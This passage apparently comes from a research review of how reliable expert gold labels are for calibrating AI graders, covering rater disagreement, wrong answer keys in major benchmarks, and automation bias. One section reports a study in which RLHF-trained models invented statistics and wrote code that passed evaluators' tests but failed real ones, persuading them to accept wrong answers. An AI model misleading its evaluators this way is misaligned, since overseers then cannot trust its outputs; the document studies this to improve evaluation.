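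The lowest correlation was for "boundaries", meaning how clearly a response conveyed the limits of an AI system. One psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2, while another used 3, 4 and 5. The first gave a 2 to 163 of the 170 responses that the second gave a 4. A pattern this consistent can't come from fatigue or carelessness. In interviews, the stricter psychiatrist reported giving high marks only to responses that explicitly reminded users they were talking to an AI and not a professional. The other was satisfied if a response didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help.

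Jafari and colleagues attribute the ratings to three clinical outlooks. One psychiatrist put avoiding harm first. Another worried that a safe but cold response could make someone close the chat and not try again, and the third stressed the user's culture and circumstances. The interviews support this explanation for the boundary ratings, but the harm ratings are harder to interpret. The paper describes 5 as the best score on every scale but treats high scores on the harm scales as signs of greater harm. It is therefore unclear whether the psychiatrist who was strictest on boundaries and gave the highest harm scores considered the responses dangerous or safe.

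Standards can also differ between countries. The clinicians who worked with Recchia and colleagues mostly had UK qualifications, but the questions and answer key were American. Two clinicians answered each question and spent a median of 29 minutes on it, yet for 97 of the 319 questions neither chose the official answer. The researchers couldn't tell whether the clinicians were wrong, the key was wrong, or British and American practice differed, and they excluded those questions from their main results. They had also deliberately selected 80% of the questions because the AI model's answer differed from the key, which would tend to bring in disputable questions.

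A disagreement over rules can look like an error even in a field with a formal grammar. Two experts in Lojban, a constructed language, checked the official answers to 48 questions about whether sentences were grammatical. One rejected both options in 18 questions because of a rule about sentence construction. The other replied that Lojban speakers disagree about whether breaking that kind of rule makes a sentence ungrammatical.

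### Do more detailed rubrics help?

The usual remedy for disagreement is a more detailed rubric. Metwally and McDuff's team at Google tried this in *A scalable framework for evaluating health language models* (2025), replacing rating scales for AI answers about metabolic health with a longer list of narrow yes-or-no questions. Raters agreed significantly more. An adaptive version, which left out questions that didn't apply to a given answer, preserved the gain and took about half as long as the rating scales.

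Raters who receive the same short list of questions can't disagree about what to look for, but the people who draw up the list can still disagree about which questions apply. For one version, three medical experts chose the questions by majority vote. For another, a Gemini model chose them and matched the experts' choices 77% of the time.

Bologna and colleagues had physicians rate some answers as a whole and others sentence by sentence. They found that rating by sentence raised agreement on some qualities and lowered it on others. They measured agreement with Randolph's kappa, which assumes chance would spread verdicts evenly across the categories.

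| Quality | Whole answer | Sentence by sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.74 | 0.90 |
| Relevance | 0.71 | 0.32 |
| Communication of risks | 0.24 | 0.43 |

A physician can check a factual claim within a single sentence, but a sentence's relevance depends on the rest of the answer. The improvement on risks is doubtful because it nearly disappeared (0.27) when the researchers combined the sentence ratings into one verdict per answer, while the gain on correctness remained (0.88). But Randolph's kappa doesn't adjust for the agreement that arises when nearly every sentence is correct, so the physicians may be less reliable at spotting errors than 0.90 suggests.

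Testing a rubric and rewriting its unclear parts can also reduce disagreement. In *Adverse Event Extraction from Discharge Summaries* (2025), agreement among annotators marking harmful events in hospital records rose from 0.532 in a pilot to 0.701 after the researchers refined the guidelines. The second figure comes from different records, so the new guidelines may not explain the whole increase. A more detailed scheme also gives annotators more distinctions to disagree about, and agreement was higher with broader categories both before and after the revision (0.675 and 0.781).

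HealthBench's physicians disagreed at a rate of 22.5% even though they were giving yes-or-no verdicts on separate criteria. Which criterion they were judging explained little of the disagreement, so rewriting the few most disputed criteria would probably not help much. The study compared only HealthBench's 34 existing criteria, so it can't rule out that a very different rubric would reduce disagreement.

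Experts may also be unable to write down everything they consider. Lin and colleagues adjusted a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, to imitate each of their nine experts. They first described the expert's background to the model, then added the criteria the expert claimed to use. Adding the criteria made the model's scores match the expert's less often in seven of the nine cases. For one expert, exact matches fell from 31.67% to about 18%. Some of the experts' knowledge may be tacit. Alternatively, the experts may have been rationalising, since they described their criteria after scoring the proposals, or the model may have been too small to make good use of the descriptions.

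Jafari and colleagues argue that better wording cannot resolve the dispute over boundaries, because the psychiatrists disagree about what an AI system owes its users. But the original criterion combined several questions. If it covered only whether the response states that it comes from an AI, both psychiatrists would probably give the same verdict. They would still disagree about how much it matters when that statement is missing, and whoever assigns points to the criterion would have to take a side.

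## Wrong labels that passed expert review

Developers know to recheck a label when two experts disagree about it, but nothing prompts them to recheck a wrong label that nobody has questioned. That label goes into the calibration set as the correct answer, so a grader's correct judgment of the item counts as an error.

The best evidence on these errors comes from the answer keys of well-known benchmarks, because other teams have rechecked them. A key is an expert's statement of the right answer, and graders compare each model's answer with it. One wrong key can do more damage than one wrong verdict, because it gives every correct answer to that question a wrong gold label.

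### Humanity's Last Exam

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti et al., 2025) contains 2,500 questions meant to be hard even for specialists. Contributors first had to show that leading AI models failed their question. More than 70,000 attempts yielded about 13,000 questions that the models failed, which expert reviewers then examined in two rounds. They rated each question's complexity and fit with the subject, and the best-reviewed questions went into the final set. After release, the organisers invited the public to report errors.

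The instructions called for precise questions with one objectively correct answer. But reviewers did not have to verify a contributor's full explanation of the answer if that would take more than five minutes.

FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for literature research, had biology and chemistry experts check the text-only questions in those subjects from Humanity's Last Exam, with help from its own tools. It estimated that 29 ± 3.7% of the answers directly conflicted with peer-reviewed publications, a finding The Decoder reported in *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*.

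One question asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, as a share of all terrestrial matter. The listed answer was oganesson, an artificial element of which scientists have made only five atoms. Chemists predict that it would be a solid, some doubt that it would behave like a noble gas, and published figures for the Earth's noble gases leave it out. Another question asked how long a single-dose ampule of medicine remains usable after being opened in a sterile environment. The listed answer was one hour. FutureHouse and an independent expert concluded that the US standard allows an hour only for vials, and that pharmacists must use an opened ampule immediately.

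An answer key can conflict with the literature and still be correct. According to a third key, observers have recorded adult snakeflies feeding on nectar. FutureHouse found no such record, but one may exist. The question still fails the benchmark's requirement, because a specialist who searched the literature would have good reason to reject the official answer.

Phan and colleagues responded with another round of review. Experts disagreed with the answer key on about 18% of the questions in biology, chemistry and health, and on 15.4% in a check across all subjects. The 18% depends on how many experts must disagree before a question counts as disputed. If one is enough, which is closer to FutureHouse's method, the figure rises to 25%. That would explain about 7 of the 11 percentage points between the 18% and FutureHouse's estimate.

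Neither rule is clearly better. Requiring a second dissenter protects a correct answer key from one reviewer's mistake, but it discards a correct objection if only one reviewer knows the relevant research. Phan and colleagues treat the 18% as ordinary expert disagreement and note that physicians often disagree about complex health topics. That explanation fits questions that call for judgment better than it fits the ampule question, which a published standard answers.

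In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked the whole benchmark. Outside experts judged each question, its answer and its explanation separately, and several AI models attempted every question eight times. A team of internal experts at Alibaba weighed the outside experts' judgments and the models' attempts. If a question was faulty but repairable, two groups of experts independently proposed corrections and the internal team decided on the final version.

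| Outcome | Questions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Kept without changes | 668 | 27% |
| Corrected and checked again | 1,143 | 46% |
| Still uncertain | 689 | 28% |

Some corrections concerned the question's wording or notation, and the uncertain group includes questions that nobody on the project had the expertise to confirm. These figures therefore do not mean that three quarters of the keys are wrong.

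The change in model scores better indicates how many questions had serious faults. Eight models scored 7 to 10 points higher on average after the revision, and 30 to 40 points higher on questions whose original statement or answer was wrong. If both versions contain the same questions, and the faulty ones account for the entire gain, then 18% to 33% of the set was faulty. This rough range is consistent with the other audits. Some of the gain may come from the revision method, because the internal experts could see which answers the models preferred.

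### Why hard benchmarks collect wrong keys

Keeping only the questions that models fail can produce a high error rate even when contributors are careful, because a model that answers correctly is marked wrong on any question whose answer key is wrong.

Suppose contributors submit 10,000 questions and 5% of the answer keys are wrong. Models answer 80% of the sound questions correctly and happen to match the wrong key on 5% of the rest. The organisers keep only the questions that the models appear to fail.

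| | Submitted | Kept, if models answer 80% of sound questions | Kept, if models answer 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound key | 9,500 | 1,900 | 475 |
| Wrong key | 500 | 475 | 475 |
| Share of keys that are wrong | 5% | 20% | 50% |

Filtering out the questions that models answer correctly removes most of the sound questions but almost none of the faulty ones, so the share with wrong answer keys rises from 5% to 20%. Better models raise this share further. If they can answer 95% of the sound questions, half of the remaining questions have wrong keys, even though contributors made no more mistakes.

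Expert reviewers therefore start with a much higher share of wrong answer keys than the original submissions had. If they caught half of the 475 wrong keys in the middle column and kept every sound question, 11% of the questions in the final set would still have wrong keys, more than twice the rate among the submissions.

*Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) measured how often the official answers were disputed in a benchmark of questions about images. Ten people had answered each question, and the researchers counted the official answer as disputed if at most three of them had given it. They found disputed answers for 13% of all questions and 53% of the questions that every model failed. The official answer to one of these was "photoshop", which only one of the ten people had given. A disputed answer may be due to an ambiguous question rather than a mistake, but in either case a model's failure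 reveals little about its ability.

A calibration set has the same problem if developers fill it with cases that a model or grader appeared to get wrong. Recchia and colleagues chose most of their medical questions this way, which may be one reason their clinicians so often rejected the official answer.

Builders can limit the damage by having new people check each question after the models have failed it. For AdVQA, another set of questions about images, two further annotators reviewed every question and the model's answer, and a third broke ties. They judged whether the model was right and whether the image contained enough information to answer. Questions stayed in the set only if at least two annotators considered them valid.

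### Using disagreement with models to find wrong keys

Wrong keys are concentrated among the questions that models fail, so those questions are a good place to look for them. Auditors run several strong models on a benchmark and select the questions where the models give the same answer and it differs from the key. Experts then need to review only this short list.

Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder checked the answer key of MMLU, a widely used collection of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) describes their preprint of December 1. Yue and Vance gave 5,406 of the questions to twelve models, four each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. On 69 questions, all twelve models chose the same answer and it differed from the key. The researchers could settle 63 of these cases,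 and the key was wrong in all of them.

One question was about how importing a Chinese-made entertainment system into the United States would affect net exports and GDP. According to the key, both would fall. All twelve models answered that net exports would fall and GDP would stay the same, which is correct because the purchase raises consumption by as much as it lowers net exports.

The models' shared answer was correct in 61 of the 63 cases. One of the other two questions had no fully correct option, and for the other, the experts chose an option that differed from both the key and the models' answer. Replacing each key with the models' answer would have added two new errors to the benchmark, plus any among the six unresolved cases.

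Correcting the 61 keys would raise each of the twelve models' scores by about 1.1 percentage points. It would not change their ranking, because all twelve lost the same marks. The corrections matter more when comparing these models with others, including weaker ones that may have matched some of the wrong keys.

Earlier evidence on this method is also encouraging, though on a smaller scale. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) tested 37 models on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question. On seven questions, at least 36 of the models chose the same answer, and it differed from the key. Six of the seven had a wrong key or more than one correct option. On 160 questions, all 37 models were marked wrong, but according to the paper, the key is correct for most of them. A question that every model misses is therefore much less likely to have a wrong key than one where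 nearly all models choose the same alternative answer.

When several models agree on an answer that differs from the key, their agreement is weaker evidence of a wrong label than the number of models suggests, because their mistakes are not independent. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) used three models to check 1,500 questions about images. On 134 of them, all the usable answers agreed with each other but not with the key. The researchers rightly call these questions candidates for review rather than errors. When two of the models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option 64% to 74% of the time, compared with 26% to 27% when the researchers paired answers from different questions at random. *Consensus is Not Verification* (2026) attributes such overlaps to training on similar data for similar goals, which gives different models the same blind spots.

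Unanimous disagreement also misses many wrong keys. Yue and Vance's comparison included 85 keys that had been corrected in *MMLU-Redux*, an earlier review in which experts checked randomly drawn questions. The twelve models unanimously disagreed with only 34 of those keys, so an audit that relied on unanimity would have missed the other 51. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), which describes the earlier review, estimates that 6.49% of the questions in the whole benchmark are faulty, counting unclear questions as well as wrong keys. The rate varied widely by subject, and the experts found faults in 57% of the virology questions they checked.

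The overlap between the two audits gives a rough estimate of how many wrong keys both missed. If unanimous disagreement catches 40% of wrong keys, as it did among the 85, then there are nearly 160 in total, since it caught 63. The two audits together found 114, which leaves more than 40 undiscovered. The real number could be higher, because mistakes that are obvious to models are probably also easier for experts to spot, which makes the overlap larger.

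Auditors could catch more wrong answer keys by requiring less agreement among models before flagging a question. In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) took the medical benchmark questions that all twelve of their main models had missed and flagged those on which at least eight models chose the same answer. They then inspected the flagged questions for recurring patterns. A looser rule gives experts more questions to review, and more of those will probably have correct answer keys.

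### Broken tests in SWE-Bench Pro

A benchmark can reject a good answer because the key is wrong, the question is ambiguous, or the grading is faulty, such as when "4.00" is marked wrong because the key is "4" (Truong, *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*). Faulty grading is a particular problem in programming benchmarks, where automated tests decide whether a solution is correct.

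SWE-Bench Pro tests whether models can add features to real software projects. Its tests come from the projects' history, and developers often wrote them to check one specific change. In February, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) recommended the benchmark as a replacement for an older one. In July, OpenAI withdrew that recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* after an audit of the 731 public tasks, and estimated that about 30% of them were broken.

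An automated filter examined the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. OpenAI then reviewed these in two ways. In one review, AI agents investigated each task several times, running tests and reading the surrounding code, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the other, experienced software engineers found 249, or 34.1%.

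Five engineers reviewed each flagged task after training on the benchmark's aims and on difficult cases. They formed their own judgments from the task description, the tests and the reference solution before seeing the filter's analysis. Each engineer assigned a fault type and a severity rating. Cases in which reviewers disagreed or had little confidence received further review.

"Not broken" was not the most common label for any of the 286 tasks. Yet the engineers' final count leaves out 37 of them, so it must also depend on something else, perhaps the severity ratings. The lack of any clear false alarm could mean that the filter was very accurate, or that the engineers expected to find faults because every task they reviewed had already been flagged and they saw the filter's reasons before finishing. Including some unflagged tasks would have helped to distinguish these explanations.

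Some tests lower a model's score by rejecting working code for lacking details the instructions never mentioned, and some instructions lower it by leaving out requirements or pointing to the wrong behavior. Other tests can raise the score because they check too little and let incomplete solutions pass. The engineers named this as the most common problem in 9.4% of all tasks, while the agents found it in only 4.1%.

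Models must have passed many of the broken tasks. The best pass rate on the benchmark had reached 80.3%. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model with that score passed at least a third of the broken ones, even if it solved every sound task. Some of those passes may come from weak tests, and others from memorised solutions or correct solutions to tasks with flawed instructions.

OpenAI did not put the remaining 445 tasks through either review. If 5% of those were broken, the total would rise by about 22 tasks, or three percentage points. Weak tests are the most likely fault among them, because when a model passes an inadequate test, there is no failure to investigate.

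### Checking the labels that nobody disputes

An audit that examines only disagreements favors the model. Suppose a model's answers match the key on 910 of 1,000 questions, for a score of 91%. Reviewers check the other 90, find that the key was wrong and the model right on 40 of them, and correct the key. The score rises to 95%. The review could not have lowered the score, because every question they checked had already been counted against the model.

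If the model and the key also share a wrong answer on 20 of the 910 matching questions, the model's true accuracy is 93%. In that case, the audit moved the score from two points too low to two points too high.

The ampule question shows how an expert and a model can make the same error. FutureHouse traced the one-hour answer to an easily misread slide on the California pharmacy board's website. It suspected that the slide had misled the question's author, and it found that AI research tools often get the same answer from the same slide. A model that repeats the mistake matches the answer key, so an audit of only the cases where the model and the key disagree would miss the question.

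Small projects routinely run this kind of one-sided check. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested models on statistics exams and reviewed only the multiple-choice questions where at most one model's answer matched the key. The researchers found two wrong keys, including one that came from confusing simple random sampling with stratified sampling. Both corrections were justified, but the procedure could not find a wrong key that two or more models had matched.

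Developers risk the same bias when they recheck only the gold labels that their grader contradicts. Every correction in the grader's favor raises its measured sensitivity and specificity, while mistakes it shares with the experts still count as correct.

The remedy is to check a random sample of the agreed labels as well. In the example, reviewers might examine 200 of the 910 matching questions and find four wrong keys. At that 2% rate, about 18 of the 910 keys would be wrong, and the model's estimated accuracy would fall from 95% to about 93%. Because the sample contains only four errors, the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 90% to 94.5%. Reviewers should see the agreed and disputed items mixed, without knowing which are which, so that they examine both equally closely.

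A small sample can also make the labels look more accurate than they are. If reviewers checked 60 labels the experts had agreed on and found no errors, the true error rate for such labels could still be as high as about 5%, or 50 wrong labels per thousand.

An AI reviewer may make the same mistakes as the models whose answers it checks. A human expert who answers the sampled questions without seeing the answer key or any model's answer would be a more independent check, but could still share a misconception with the question's author.

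## When a persuasive answer misleads the expert

An expert has to read an AI's answer to grade it, and a wrong answer may be persuasive enough that the expert passes it. In some labelling projects, the expert also sees an AI's score, verdict or summary before deciding. Developers can withhold the AI's verdict, but not the answer. If the verdict comes from the grader they are calibrating, or from a similar model, experts who are swayed by it will also make the grader look more accurate than it is.

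### Wrong answers that earn approval

Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a model to produce outputs that people are likely to approve of, so a convincing wrong answer can earn as much reward as a right one. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this training makes mistakes harder to spot. They had people judge the outputs of small language models from before and after the training, without telling them which were which.

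The evaluators were experienced readers and programmers, but they had little time. The team hired 35 people through the freelancing site Upwork, mostly self-described teachers, writers, editors or college students, for the questions about long passages. They had three minutes to choose between two answers and could see the passage and the model's argument. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering evaluated the programs. They had ten minutes and could run their own tests.

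| Task | Wrong outputs accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, with a reward model built for the task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, with a general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training barely changed how often the models were right. In the first row, the evaluators' specificity (the share of wrong outputs they rejected) fell from 59% to 35%, below the 50% expected from a coin toss.

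Before training, the question-answering model often contradicted itself, for example by first arguing for one answer and then defending the other. After training, its arguments were consistent and its invented evidence was more believable. One evaluator accepted a wrong answer because "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct", but the model had made up the statistics. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators thought of. In one example, its program passed all of the evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the benchmark's, while the untrained model's program passed 58.3% of the benchmark's but failed the evaluator's first test.

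In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute the explanation. They found that the training code cut the passages so short that, by GPT-4o's estimate, 86–88% of the questions became unanswerable. The reward model was never given the passages. A model trained this way can learn only to sound right. When they repaired the set-up for one of the three conditions and switched to a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and the signs of misleading behavior disappeared.

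The critique weakens the claim that ordinary training teaches models to mislead people, but Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study. Whatever made the outputs persuasive, evaluators short of time accepted 48% to 70% of the wrong ones.

### Experts reading answers in their own field

A physician or mathematician who labels a calibration set usually knows more than these evaluators and has more time. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors in Scholarly Question-Answering*, Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026) studied a group close to the best case for expert knowledge. Ten scientists with 10 to 45 years of research experience each wrote twelve questions about their own papers, then thought aloud as they read an AI system's answers.

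All ten scientists noticed unprompted that the system had misinterpreted something in their work. Only one noticed invented citation details, such as false authors or page numbers, apparently because the scientist's own name was wrong. The researchers then gave the scientists a list of errors to look for, and eight found invented citation details (although the paper's discussion names only five of them). The system used Mixtral 8x7B, a small and now dated model, so the errors may not be typical of current systems. But the scientists' habit of checking the substance and trusting the references probably is typical.

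Other evaluators also seem to rely on appearances when the work gets harder. In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) had people assess several chatbots over three rounds of increasingly demanding tasks. As the tasks became denser, the evaluators relied more on surface cues and let well-written wrong answers pass. This evidence is weaker because the tasks and the assessment forms changed at the same time.

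Research mathematics is a demanding test of expert judgment because checking a proof means following the whole argument. In February 2026, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues published ten questions from their unpublished research in *First Proof* (2026). They kept their answers encrypted for about a week while companies and members of the public tried to solve the problems with AI. The organisers did not grade the solutions in this informal round, according to *First Proof Second Batch* (2026), which describes a later graded round.

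OpenAI posted an internal model's attempts at all ten problems on February 14 and initially believed that its proof for the second was likely correct. Six days later, *Our First Proof submissions* (OpenAI, 2026) reported that the company had read the organisers' commentary and other mathematicians' analysis and now considered that proof incorrect. OpenAI still thought at least five of the other proofs had a high chance of being correct. For some problems, people at OpenAI had picked the best of several attempts by eye, which favors the proof that looks most convincing. OpenAI doesn't say whether it chose the second proof this way.

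The organisers' comments on their own tests with public models show how experts find such errors. Paul Nelson, who set the second problem, had asked whether a single function could work for every object in a family of mathematical objects. Some AI attempts chose a different function for each object, which solves a much easier problem with a well-known solution. ChatGPT 5.2 Pro's best attempt avoided that mistake but relied on a strategy that Nelson knew could not work even in the simplest case. He therefore looked for the first claim that was too strong, and found it in an existence claim labelled "standard" in the proof.

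Mohammed Abouzaid's problem was about smoothing a surface made of flat faces. The best AI proofs smoothed the surface near each corner and edge, then joined the pieces. Abouzaid could tell that something was missing because the proofs never showed that the separate choices were compatible. A careful reading of one proof located the error, a claim that one can choose non-overlapping regions around the edges and corners, which is impossible because every edge ends at a corner.

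Both mathematicians had solved the problem themselves and knew where the hard steps in a proof had to be. An expert without that knowledge has to check line by line, and a false step may look like a routine citation. In Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, Abouzaid describes the typical reaction to such errors: "No human who would know what all these words mean would make this mistake!" Mathematicians can usually assume that a colleague who uses the vocabulary fluently has the basics right, but they can't assume this of an AI. According to the article, models also sometimes overstate a published result or bury the crucial mistake in a tedious calculation. Experts were not unanimous about one of the six Google proofs that seemed correct.

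This reversed judgment shows that a strong research team can be wrong about a proof it has studied, and that a specialist who knows the problem can correct the mistake within days. One case isn't enough to estimate how often experts accept wrong proofs.

### Seeing the AI's verdict first

*EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) tested what raters do when an AI's verdict is wrong. Twelve people with teaching experience scored 12 teaching videos from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. They first scored the videos on their own, then saw an AI system's score and explanation for each item, rated how far they agreed with it, and could change their own score. The researchers had replaced some of the AI's scores with ones at least two points higher or lower. The instructions warned that the AI could be wrong but didn't mention planted errors.

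On average, the raters marked clear disagreement with the AI on 44% of the 26 planted errors. They did so on 29% of the errors that were two points off and 55% of those that were four points off. They also disagreed with 10% of the AI scores that were about right.

Missing an error did not necessarily make a rater's own score worse, because raters had already recorded their scores and seldom changed them. They changed 21% of their scores on the planted items and 17% on the items where the AI was right. The paper reports that 17% of the changed scores on planted items moved toward the error, which would be about 11 of 312 scores. But that percentage may refer to all 312 scores, as a comparable figure in the paper does, in which case about 53 moved toward the error, which is most of the changes. No raters saw the AI's scores from the start, so the experiment can't show how many labels the blind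 round protected.

After the raters saw the AI's scores, their agreement rose from a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.38 to 0.50. This is poor evidence that the labels improved, because raters who all move toward the same AI score will agree more even if that score is wrong.

Trials with physicians show larger effects. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 randomized trial in Pakistan, in which physicians with 20 hours of training in using AI worked through six fictional cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT. One group received error-free advice, while the other received advice with deliberate, clinically significant errors in three of the cases. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of the 44 physicians consulted ChatGPT, and that those who received flawed advice scored significantly lower. According to the newsletter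 AI-Rx, they averaged 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for the other group. If the errors lowered scores only on the three affected cases, the gap on those cases was about 23 percentage points.

Part of that gap may reflect the loss of good advice, because the trial had no group working without AI. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reviews a study of 223 health professionals that did include an unaided baseline. Correct AI advice made accurate decisions much more likely, but incorrect advice lowered accuracy significantly below that baseline.

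Experience helps, but only to a degree. *Augmentation or erosion*, another review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from a new AI product. The suggestions were correct for the first ten mammograms, which built trust, and wrong for 12 of the remaining 40.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
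|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These radiologists saw only a rating, without a persuasive explanation. According to the review, fluent language plausibly makes people defer more, but none of the studies it found tested this directly. Diagnosing a patient also differs from grading an answer against a criterion, so the size of the effect may not carry over to gold labels. The risk is probably highest for answers that are hard to check, since *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer more to an AI when its output is difficult to verify.

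### When AI assistance finds real errors

Keeping AI out of the process can also let errors through. In Dong and colleagues' study, a video about cell division wrongly placed DNA replication in prophase I, when it happens earlier, in interphase. The AI caught the mistake, but all 12 raters accepted the explanation as essentially correct, and one commented that they lacked the knowledge to judge it.

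On the items without planted errors, the raters' average distance from the reference score fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points after they saw the AI's scores. But the researcher who settled the reference scores had also read the AI's comments. Against references based only on the raters' blind scores, the improvement was 0.05 to 0.10 points, and some of that could come from the raters taking a second look.

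AI checkers have also found errors in research mathematics. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that OSVerify, an AI proof checker, found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven preprints released by OpenAI. Experts confirmed the mistakes, which OpenAI's internal review had missed, though the main conclusions survived. But AI checks can give false reassurance. ChatGPT and Codex found nothing wrong with another manuscript in three reviews, and OSVerify then caught an error that broke the proof.

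An expert can check a specific objection by going to the line in question, but a verdict of "no errors found" gives them no particular line to check. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026), two mathematically trained authors reviewed 29 errors that an AI had flagged in AI-written proofs. They confirmed 26 and overturned three, so they did not simply accept everything, but they read the AI's analysis before deciding and may have confirmed too many.

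In medicine, the benefit of AI help seems to depend on who receives it. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that AI suggestions improved the diagnoses of less experienced physicians but not those of specialists. Biased suggestions greatly reduced the gain. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, a randomized trial, general cardiologists working with an AI made fewer errors overall. They reported clinically significant hallucinations in 6.5% of its responses and, according to the paper, usually recognised them. The 6.5% would not include any hallucinations they overlooked.

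### Which safeguards have been tested on experts?

| Safeguard | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Labelling before seeing an AI verdict | Used with 12 raters, but not compared with the reverse order |
| Hiding the source of the answer | Weak before-and-after evidence from clinicians |
| A list of specific errors to look for | Ten scientists found more errors with it; no control group |
| Written reasons | No test of whether they improve labels |
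| Reference solutions and marking schemes | Benefit measured on automated graders, not experts |
| Planted errors | Tested on 12 raters as a way to measure vigilance |
| More time | No comparison of experts given different amounts of time |

Even without a direct test, there is a good case for having experts label answers before they see the AI's verdict. The verdict can't influence the first label, and any later change is on record. Developers can then use the AI's objections to find mistakes without losing the original judgment. They could also test whether the order matters by letting a random half of their experts see the verdict first. Where experts have already seen AI material, developers can at least look for signs of bias, as the Open Proof Corpus team did with its AI summaries.

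Hiding which model wrote an answer protects against graders' prejudice about the model, but it doesn't keep a persuasive answer from misleading them. In *FindTheFlaws*, one clinician agreed with a model less often after being warned that it did badly on the questions, though other clinicians did not. Hiding the source would prevent that kind of shift. But Wen and colleagues' evaluators accepted more of the trained model's mistakes even though they did not know which outputs came from it.

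*From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (2025) proposes removing the persuasive language as well when evaluating simulations of human behavior. Evaluators could examine what the simulated people did, such as how they voted or spent money, without reading their explanations. The paper suggests that experts who don't build simulations may be especially easy to mislead, but this and the benefit of removing the explanations are still hypotheses. Developers couldn't use this approach for a legal memo, because the wording is part of what the expert has to judge.

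Mathematicians can come closer to a verdict that doesn't depend on how well a proof is written by using formal proofs, which a computer checks step by step. *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026) examined ten results that an OpenAI model had proved and then formalised. A successful check establishes the encoded statement, given its definitions and assumptions, but a mathematician still has to confirm that this statement is the theorem OpenAI announced.

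Reference solutions help automated graders. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025) compares models' scores for competition proofs, on a scale from 0 to 7, with those of human experts. OpenAI's o3 differed from the experts by an average of 1.68 points with no supporting material, 1.33 with a reference solution, 1.07 with a marking scheme and 0.96 with both. With neither, its scores averaged 0.92 points higher than the experts'. The experts also had marking schemes and reference solutions, and none graded without them for comparison.

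These materials can introduce errors. A Gemini model wrote the marking schemes that Ma and colleagues' experts used, and the experts judged about 85% of them reasonable and of high quality. The rest could have led an expert toward the wrong steps. Ma and colleagues told the experts not to treat the schemes as rigid checklists, but the purpose was to give fair credit to proofs that used a different method. The three overturned objections in *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* arose in a similar way, when the AI compared correct proofs with a longer published one and marked them down for omitting a case that the problem didn't ask for.

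Written reasons may help the people who review labels more than the expert who writes them. The reason given by the evaluator who cited invented statistics only repeated the model's argument, but the researchers could see from it exactly what had gone wrong. The rater's comment about cell division was also useful, because it showed that a biologist needed to check the label.

More time should help, but only if experts spend it on the right parts of the answer. The programmers in Wen and colleagues' study spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the untrained model's (558 seconds against 540) but judged them less accurately. The scientists had two-hour sessions for twelve answers about their own papers, but only one noticed invented citation details without a list to work from.

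Developers can plant errors to measure how often experts miss them, though this doesn't prevent the experts' mistakes. Planted errors take work to prepare. Dong and colleagues altered 34 scores and had to discard eight because the raters had reached no clear consensus or spotting the error required outside knowledge. Planted errors may also differ from natural ones. Wen and colleagues tried a detection method that could identify a deliberately sabotaged model's outputs almost perfectly, but it did little better than chance on their own trained model.

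Dong and colleagues planted errors in the AI's verdicts. To measure how easily a persuasive answer misleads experts, developers would need to plant errors in the answers instead, for example by inserting a false step into a sound proof. The share of these flawed answers that an expert rejects estimates that expert's specificity for such flaws. If an expert rejects 24 of 30, the estimate is 80%, but the true figure could plausibly be between about 63% and 90%.

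## Panels, discussion and adjudication

Even a good expert misses some errors, so careful teams ask more than one about each output. They need a rule for turning several verdicts into one gold label. Some rules only count verdicts, while others let the experts exchange reasons or leave the decision to someone senior. The rule affects how many labels are wrong, how much expert time labeling takes, and whether anyone can later tell easy items from ones the experts disagreed on.

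### Two readers and a third

One design that needs relatively few readings has two experts label every output independently and a third label only the outputs on which they disagree. Suppose each expert errs on 10% of outputs and their errors are independent. The first two are both wrong on 1% of outputs (0.1 × 0.1) and disagree on 18%. The third expert gets a tenth of the disagreements wrong, which adds 1.8%, so 2.8% of the final labels are wrong, compared with 10% for a single expert. Labelling 500 outputs this way takes about 1,090 readings.

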